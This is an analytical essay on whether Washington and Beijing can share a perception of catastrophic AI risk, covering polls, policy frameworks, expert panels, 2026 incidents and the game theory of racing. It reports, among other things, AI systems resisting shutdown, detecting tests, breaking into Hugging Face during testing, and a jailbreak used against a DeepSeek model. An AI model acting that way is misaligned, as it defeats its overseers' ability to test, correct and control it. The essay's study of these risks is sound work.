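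The United States has moved the other way on the danger that people may not understand or control AI. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's July 2025 policy, tells federal agencies to test whether the most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with making chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It also notes that researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer, and it calls for research on controlling AI. But it treats this lack of understanding mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence, where systems have to be predictable.

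| Danger | US order of 2023, now revoked | US Action Plan, 2025 | China's framework, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with making weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI escaping human control | Yes | Only as a problem of reliability | Yes |

### What experts and the public think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, which does not separate Americans from Chinese. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and only about 15 per cent of those invited took part. They gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median rose to 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause would be humans' inability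 to control advanced AI, although this narrower event cannot be more likely. The answers show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they are a poor measure of how large it is.

The Center for Long-term AI in Beijing surveyed people in China about the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. About 27 per cent of the 566 respondents supported the pause, while more than 90 per cent wanted rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in services to the public. These answers suggest that in China support for regulating AI does not imply support for slowing it down, though the respondents volunteered and were probably more interested in AI than most Chinese people.

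The two publics differ much more on whether AI does more good than harm. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 per cent agreed, and in the United States 39 per cent did. Ipsos questioned about 1,000 people online in each of the two countries, and its Chinese sample was more urban, educated and well off than the country's population. That could explain part of the 44-point gap, but hardly all of it. People can think AI is beneficial on the whole and still fear a catastrophe, so the answers are weak evidence of how either public sees catastrophic risk.

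In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might cause the end of the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The figure is probably higher now, since ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that public concern about catastrophic risk had been growing before the September summit. There seems to be no Chinese poll of similar size with the same wording, so nobody can say whether the two publics share this fear. In Nathan Sears's theory, the power of domestic groups is what counts, and Chinese people have fewer ways than Americans to press their fears on their government.

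### Why each side doubts the other

Many Chinese commentators think American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed in July with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, and expected more American controls whatever the talks produced.

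On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent described the agreement on military AI in a CNBC interview, where he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic raised a similar concern when he announced a slowdown in September, warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious threat to national security, ABC News reports.

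The chip controls are almost useless as evidence of American beliefs about AI, because a government that feared AI would want to keep the best chips from its rival, and so would a government that only wanted to win. They therefore don't show that Americans use safety as an excuse, though someone in Beijing could conclude that from all this. The controls still harm the talks, because Chinese officials have to consider whether anything they reveal about their models' dangers will become a reason for the next restriction.

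American officials suspect that Chinese talk of safety serves diplomatic ends. Kratsios wrote that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and the 2025 Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. In July 2025 China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI, where, as at the UN, it could expect support from many of the developing countries it has courted. On 19 November 2026, as Xi called in Shenzhen for cooperation on safety, Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

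Some Americans also suspect that "safety" in China mostly means censorship. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and the national standard for AI services begins its list of dangers with content that violates "core socialist values". The suspicion is fair for much of Chinese regulation, but it fits TC260's framework less well. The framework warns Chinese companies about AI that copies itself, which a government that cared only about its image abroad and political speech at home would have had little reason to do.

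Both suspicions can be partly true, and the underlying fear can still be real. Chinese diplomats may like AI safety because it wins China friends abroad, and Chinese scientists may have put loss of control into the framework because they were worried about it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that both had also proclaimed AI's value in global competition, which made bold joint action very difficult.

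Russia has so far played a much smaller part in these exchanges. It was not at Bletchley, and it did not join the American and Chinese statement on nuclear decisions. In 2017 President Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which is close to what Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 ("Whoever wins with AI wins"). When Putin has spoken of danger, he has often meant a Western monopoly over AI. Since 2023 Russia has also voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. Its position on nuclear decisions matters most, because Soviet designers worked on the "Dead Hand" automatic launch system. Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, on nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Such talks would be a natural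 place to ask Russia for the pledge that Xi and Biden made in Lima.

### How far the two governments share each fear

Washington and Beijing have probably come closest to a shared perception of risk on the question of letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. Both leaders publicly endorsed the same sentence, and each has an obvious reason of his own to mean it, so each can be fairly confident of what the other believes. This is probably mutual knowledge and may be common knowledge. But the sentence covers very little, since an officer with five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation still counts as a human in control. The two governments have not publicly discussed how AI might give that officer false warnings. For other military decisions, the only evidence is Bessent's account, and unless Beijing confirms it, outsiders have little basis for assuming more than parallel belief.

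The second-best candidate for a shared perception of catastrophic risk is the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Both governments list it in documents for their own companies and agencies, so it passes the test of consistency better than any other risk discussed here. Neither has to blame the other, because both fear terrorists who could strike either country. Specialists also read each other's work. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the Chinese company Tencent had referred to American safety tests in a white paper. Mutual knowledge therefore probably exists among the specialists. There is less evidence of it among the leaders, since the published accounts of their 2026 meetings do not mention the subject.

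Both governments talk about cyberattack constantly, and each knows that the other is worried, but much of what each fears is an attack by the other. When Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous because hackers use them against Americans, he is describing a threat from a rival. Criminals and runaway software pose a mutual risk because they could harm both countries, and the incident channel might help the two governments tell such harm from an attack by the other. So far, though, they have described cyberattack mainly as something the other side does.

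Loss of control is the hardest to judge, because the two governments use similar words but may mean different things. Xi said at the September summit, and again in Shenzhen, that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent promised to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Xi could mean systems that escape their makers, as TC260 does. He could also mean weapons that fire without orders, or companies that escape the party's supervision. Bessent's later remarks suggest he meant weapons. Scientists in both countries fear runaway AI, and some officials do too, but there is little evidence that both leaders do.

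The tests of sincerity give little help. Neither government has publicly given up a model, a training run or a military programme because of this fear, and neither has offered to let the other check its laboratories. The slowdowns of September 2026 came from American companies, and Trump told the reporters in Ireland that he saw little need for a slowdown. Frightened governments can fail these tests too, so the failures do not show that either leader is unworried. But neither Xi nor Trump has seen the other make a sacrifice that would be hard to explain without the fear.

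## The argument that AI risk can become a shared perception

The American and Chinese governments could still come to share a fear of advanced AI. The case for thinking so has five premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would harm both countries.
2. Each government can check the evidence of the danger for itself.
3. Both governments listen to some of the same experts.
4. If an AI system caused a serious accident, both would blame the technology and not each other.
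5. Each government fears the catastrophe more than it wants to win.

If all five are true, Washington and Beijing can come to share a perception of AI risk and act on it. Without common harm, there is no mutual risk to perceive. A government can learn of the danger, and learn that its rival knows too, from evidence, experts or accidents, so strength in one may make up for weakness in another. The balance between fear and ambition matters mostly afterwards, when governments decide what to do about a danger they both see.

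### Would both countries suffer?

Not all AI risks are mutual. The clearest mutual one is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this could happen. Developers train a system partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Gaining power and resources would help a system achieve almost any goal, and so would preventing anyone from switching it off. A system far more capable than people might therefore resist correction, and could harm them by using up resources they need. It could also copy itself across the internet, so the country that built it would be no safer than its rival.

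Terrorists or criminals could also misuse AI to attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. They might attack only one of the rival states, but both are exposed, and a contagious disease would not stay where they released it.

Governments talk most about a different danger, which is that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses this fear, using AGI to mean AI at least as able as the most competent humans at every mental task. The paper takes the term "decisive strategic advantage" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as superiority great enough for "complete world domination". That would be a disaster for the loser, but the winner might welcome it.

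| Danger | Who would suffer | Mutual risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Everyone, whoever built the system | Yes |
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | Whoever they attack, and everyone if a disease spreads | Mostly |
| One side's decisive advantage | The side that falls behind | No |
| A war to prevent that advantage | Both, since both have nuclear weapons | Yes |

Experts disagree about which of these dangers to expect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts published opinions into three groups. In the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will control it and overpower everyone else. In the extinction doctrine, humans will lose control of superintelligent AI and probably die out or lose power permanently. In the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work without making one state supreme or ending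 civilisation. A government that accepts the dominance doctrine will mainly fear its rival.

The dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree on how fast AI will advance, and differ mostly over whether its developers could control it. A startling new model may therefore make a government more afraid of both losing control of AI and falling behind its rival. Ozone research did not make states more afraid of their rivals, because nobody thought ozone depletion would give a country a military advantage.

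A government can accept that it faces a mutual risk without settling this dispute, because it only has to think that control might fail. A state convinced that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would also have to consider war, and Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked a nuclear war over Cuba. The risk of misuse depends least on these forecasts, because a group that used AI to make a dangerous pathogen would threaten both countries even if no one ever built a superintelligence.

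### What a rival could check

Researchers can test an AI model as often as they like, whereas nobody could test the theory of nuclear winter by rehearsing a nuclear war. Some models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that training produced so that others can download and run the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published by Singapore's AI safety institute, puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones. A danger that Americans find in a closed model will therefore often appear within about a year in a model that Chinese scientists can examine.

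Safety tests of open-weight models can persuade people who distrust the testers. The US government's AI testing centre reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. Beijing had good reason to suspect the motives behind this report, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so any Chinese laboratory could repeat the test.

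It would be better still if each side tested its own models. If a Chinese company reported that its own system had deceived its testers, the result would be inconvenient for the company, and rivals find inconvenient results the most persuasive. But each side would have to design its own tests. Otherwise, agreement between their results would add as little evidence as the Soviet calculations of nuclear winter did.

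Counts of repairs to open-source software may be the nearest equivalent to an ozone measurement. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced AI models to look for them. Firefox's code is public, so engineers in Shanghai can read the repairs and judge how serious the flaws were. Such counts show that AI has become good at finding weaknesses, which matters to any country that runs the same software, but they don't show whether humans could control a much more capable system.

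The two sides would also need a common way to grade what they found. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale whose highest level, 5, describes failed control mechanisms, corrections that no longer work and large-scale harm. A shared scale would provide the definition that the incident channel announced in September lacks.

Secrecy is a problem. The UN panel found that developers design most of the safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Models can also sometimes detect tests, and may then behave better than they otherwise would.

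When models can detect that they are being tested, reassuring results become much less useful than alarming ones. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and its test finds the tendency 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 8 per cent. If the model often detects the test, so that the test finds the tendency only 20 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 26 per cent. An alarming result would be equally convincing in either case. Rivals can therefore learn more easily from tests that they share a danger than that the other side's models are safe.

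Some of the most persuasive evidence of AI risk is too dangerous to publish. Researchers can measure biological risk by studying how much a model improves an ordinary person's ability to make a weapon. A detailed positive result would help anyone who wanted to make one, and neither government is likely to share it with its rival. The two sides could instead share the study's design and each run it at home. Their experts could then check each other's conclusions without exchanging instructions for making a weapon.

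A test of today's models also cannot settle what a superintelligence would do. The UN panel calls this general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late to be useful. The evidence on loss of control is therefore closer to the ozone science of 1974, when chemists knew the reaction but had not yet measured any ozone loss, than to that of 1988. Laboratories have recorded models breaking their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, which is some evidence of the mechanism but not evidence that it would cause a careful developer to lose control.

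### Experts whom both sides hear

Four international projects now bring American and Chinese specialists together to assess the dangers of AI.

More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February. The report found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing them were improving but insufficient. The state newspaper *China Daily* covered it approvingly in Xu (2026), *Seminar discusses global challenges and the need for shared governance*.

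The 40 members of the UN's scientific panel serve in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. In its preliminary report in July, the panel concluded that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said in the press release announcing the report that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). The panel plans a fuller report in 2027.

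The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the best-known Track II dialogue on AI, meaning unofficial talks between scientists and others. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth meeting, in April. The signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. They asked states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse as a common threat, and warned that within a year people with little technical skill would have some of a state's hacking abilities. They treated this as a warning of later problems, including loss of control.

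The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and officials in May. It describes models that undermine human oversight as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control.

| Project | Latest statement | Chinese participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | Adviser nominated by the government | Individual experts |
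| International Dialogues on AI Safety | April 2026 | Yao and Zhang, among others | Russell, among others |
| UN scientific panel | July 2026 | Two members | Two members |
| Singapore Consensus | July 2026 | Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and a state research academy | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft |

These experts seem to have influence in Beijing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese interest in AI safety began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. By attending the Bletchley summit and signing a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, they helped make the subject respectable as a possible policy priority. China later set up its own AI safety body, whose leaders include Yao and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to halt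 work on superintelligence, has an interest in finding encouraging signs, but the statements it collects are public. Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction both "in the short-term and the long-term".

Participants in an off-the-record meeting in July observed that the categories of risk in the international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law, according to notes published in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). This is much like how Haas thought epistemic communities gain influence, with experts supplying the terms in which officials later think. Fudan University in Shanghai has also welcomed the UN panel as a source of facts that every country can refer to.

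The American government is now the harder of the two to persuade. It backed the first International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second. The Singapore Consensus lists British, Japanese, Korean and EU officials as contributors, but no American government body. When the UN panel presented its findings to governments in Geneva in July, the White House sent a senior adviser, who spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

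The agreement among the four projects is also less independent than it seems. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, helped to found the International Dialogues and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Russell, Yao and Zhang also belong to the last two. A government that distrusted Bengio could dismiss all four projects at once, and even one that trusted him should not count their agreement as four separate findings.

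One reply is that Washington does listen to some experts. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from five American developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, before release. If its specialists and their Chinese counterparts compared testing methods, as Scott Bessent has suggested they will, neither side would have to accept a UN panel's authority. Specialist talks on narrower subjects have also produced results, such as a joint statement of priorities for biosecurity and AI from the NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association.

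Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, concludes that the remaining obstacles are more political than technical, because specialists have already discussed many of the problems in such talks. This seems right about misuse, but experts remain divided about superintelligence.

### How people read the events of 2026

Warnings work best when neither side can blame the other. Several events in 2026 test whether that would happen with AI.

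On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced it was restricting access to its most advanced model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software (Herzog, Berke and colleagues 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The UN panel reports that advanced models found flaws that had survived decades of human review, some in widely used operating systems. The same ability that would help attackers exploit flaws can also help defenders repair them.

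The danger came from the technology, but it also mattered who had it. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations so that they could fix their systems first. An American company and its partners therefore knew about weaknesses in software that Chinese hospitals and banks may also run. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, according to the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. Like the chip controls, they could have come from fear of the technology or a wish to keep it from rivals.

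The Chinese reaction is hard to judge. At the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe, some participants thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only after seeing evidence of AGI. Others thought recent American actions and new models had already begun to change policymakers' minds. Yao and Zhang signed the London declaration in the same month as Anthropic's announcement, so at least some Chinese scientists treated AI hacking as a danger to everyone.

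The clearest case of a shared interpretation came that summer. Unreleased models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, and reached its internal data and passwords. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. Tsinghua CISS cites reports that a Chinese open-weight model from Zhipu AI helped contain the intrusion. It concludes that autonomous systems are becoming more capable and that countries need to cooperate when these systems fail. Other American developers reported similar intrusions during tests.

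It was unusually easy for American and Chinese writers to agree about this incident. The developer and the victim were both American, so Washington had no rival to blame and Beijing had no accusation to answer. The Chinese version also flattered China. A fairer test would be a Chinese model breaking into an American hospital. The response to COVID-19 gives little reason to expect calm in that case. American officials would want to know whether someone had deliberately sent the model, and Chinese officials would have the same reasons to withhold records that they had in 2020.

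AI-assisted attacks by people have divided the two sides more. The Singapore Consensus reports that such misuse has risen steeply, and criminals in principle threaten everyone. But the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have also warned about AI and hacking. According to Mishcon de Reya, analysts expect that capable states will still carry out the most advanced operations, while criminals and activists will be limited to commercial and open-source tools.

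IOActive (2026), a security company, quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that his agency had dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May, and that about 75 per cent appeared to have links with hostile states, including Russia, China and Iran. He described cyber security as a contest with capable adversaries. His figures cover all attacks, not just those that used AI, but officials who see cyber security this way will probably see a rival behind the next serious attack.

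| Event in 2026 | Main thing people blamed | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos finds hidden software flaws | The technology | Mixed: warnings from scientists, but also export controls |
| Models enter real systems during tests | The technology and its developers | Chinese commentators call for cooperation |
| People use AI to attack computers | Criminals and hostile states | Mostly suspicion |

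Governments could prepare for ambiguous events. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) has proposed a shared map of how people misuse AI, with briefings meant to give governments "a common reading". Tsinghua CISS suggests that the two countries agree on which kinds of infrastructure to protect and draw up a voluntary list of unacceptable AI activity in cyberspace. Such preparation would help much more with accidents, where both sides want to find the cause, than with espionage, which both countries practise and neither wants to explain.

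### Whether the fear would outweigh the prize

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the idea that states should race to AGI, but they set out the reasoning behind it carefully:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI when its rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other state is racing already, or is likely to.

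Together, these points suggest that a state should speed up its own work and slow its rivals down. Supporters add that speeding up would bring AGI's enormous benefits sooner, and that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make such models safe.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of the argument that takes loss of control seriously. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argued that a country needs a healthy lead so that it can give up part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, then use its strength to bring others into an international safety regime.

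Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use invented scores to illustrate how racers see the situation. If neither state races, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each state races regardless of what the other does.

The scores leave out the chance that racing causes a loss of control. Suppose a loss of control would lower each state's score by 10 points, a little over three times the harm of falling behind. Racing alone is then worse than joint restraint if it raises the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points. If the rival is already racing, staying out is better only if joining in would raise the chance by more than another 20 percentage points. If the harm is 100 points instead of 10, the thresholds fall to 1 and 2 percentage points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order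 of their scores matters, so these thresholds are just illustrative.

Estimates of the danger fall in the range where such thresholds would matter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic result at 20 per cent. But these estimates cover the whole danger, and the decision to race depends on how much the race would add to it. Two officials could both accept 10 per cent and still disagree about racing, because one thinks the danger comes from haste and the other from the technology itself.

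Rival states might also disagree about what they are trying to avoid. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. For an official who thinks permanent domination by the other side is nearly as bad as extinction, even a large shared danger may not justify stopping.

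Opponents of racing have several answers. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and lets the least cautious developer decide the outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would gain complete domination. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat the countermeasures that protect nuclear weapons. If he is right, a state that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack, and falling behind would be less dangerous than racers think.

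Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the United States to have a long enough lead to use some of it for safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Aschenbrenner also seems to assume that China would not attack as the United States approached superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues reasonably doubt that Washington could count on this. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do as people intended, so it might not use its lead for safety.

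Some scholars think the race to superintelligence is largely a story. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, writes that the narrative of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The narrative gives American technology companies an argument against regulation. Rendall and colleagues find no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and no clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that Washington had loosened some controls on advanced chips, which is odd for a government that believes it is in such a race.

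The evidence for this view is decent but incomplete. The UN panel cites estimates that China had about 15 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and the United States about 75 per cent, so it is not obvious that China could sprint. Tanner and colleagues' participants said that the Chinese state mostly pursues the spread of AI through the economy. But Tanner and colleagues found that Chinese companies talk about AGI and superintelligence much as American ones do, and the head of Alibaba has called AGI his company's main goal. Private companies can start a race that neither government chose. The United States also tightened its chip controls again in November, after Rendall and colleagues had written.

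A false American belief that China is racing to build AI can become true. A Chinese official who hears American leaders talk of winning has reason to expect them to race, and in an assurance game that expectation is enough to make China race too. But if the belief is false, better information about Chinese intentions could remove some of the American motive for racing without anyone becoming more afraid of AI.

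Nathan Sears died before these events, but his theory suggests that macrosecuritization will fail for AI. The balance of power between the United States and China is unsettled, and AI could unsettle it further. American technology companies have the money and access to promote the race as a matter of national survival, while scientists who warn of loss of control have had less success with the Trump administration. Trump himself has largely adopted the narrative of national survival, and Xi Jinping speaks of common safety while building a rival international organisation for AI. All three of Sears's variables therefore point in roughly the same direction as they did for atomic energy in 1946.

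One large difference from 1946 is that, as Rendall and colleagues observe, no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Each therefore has a selfish reason to share any method that keeps AI under control, much as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could do this even if it still wanted to win. The main objection is that a more controllable AI is also more useful, so some safety methods would strengthen the rival as well. That objection is much weaker for research on testing models or detecting deception than for methods that make models obey orders more reliably.

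Giving up the race itself would take much more. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The two governments would limit the computation used to train a model, track advanced chips and inspect the data centres that hold them. Nobody outside a monitored site could own more than 16 top-end chips or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run, so chip inspections might become less useful over time.

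### The strongest and weakest premises

The premise about common harm is the strongest, especially for misuse by third parties, because a government can accept it without believing in superintelligence or trusting its rival. The premise about evidence is nearly as strong for what AI can already do, but much weaker for systems nobody has built. Shared experts have given both countries the same vocabulary for the danger, but they have better access to the Chinese government than to the American one.

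There is little reason to expect both sides to interpret a disaster the same way. They have done so after accidents in which the country at fault was also the victim, but a disaster large enough to change policy would probably cross a border. The weakest premise is that fear would outweigh the prize. The American president publicly rejects it, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say with confidence what Xi would give up.

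A shared perception of the risk of misuse could still develop without these two premises, because both countries can screen orders for synthetic DNA or warn each other about a stolen model without abandoning the race. Loss of control is different because the methods for preventing it, though they may be easy to share, might not work. The only remaining protection would then be to stop, which would require each government to believe that the other was frightened enough to stop too.
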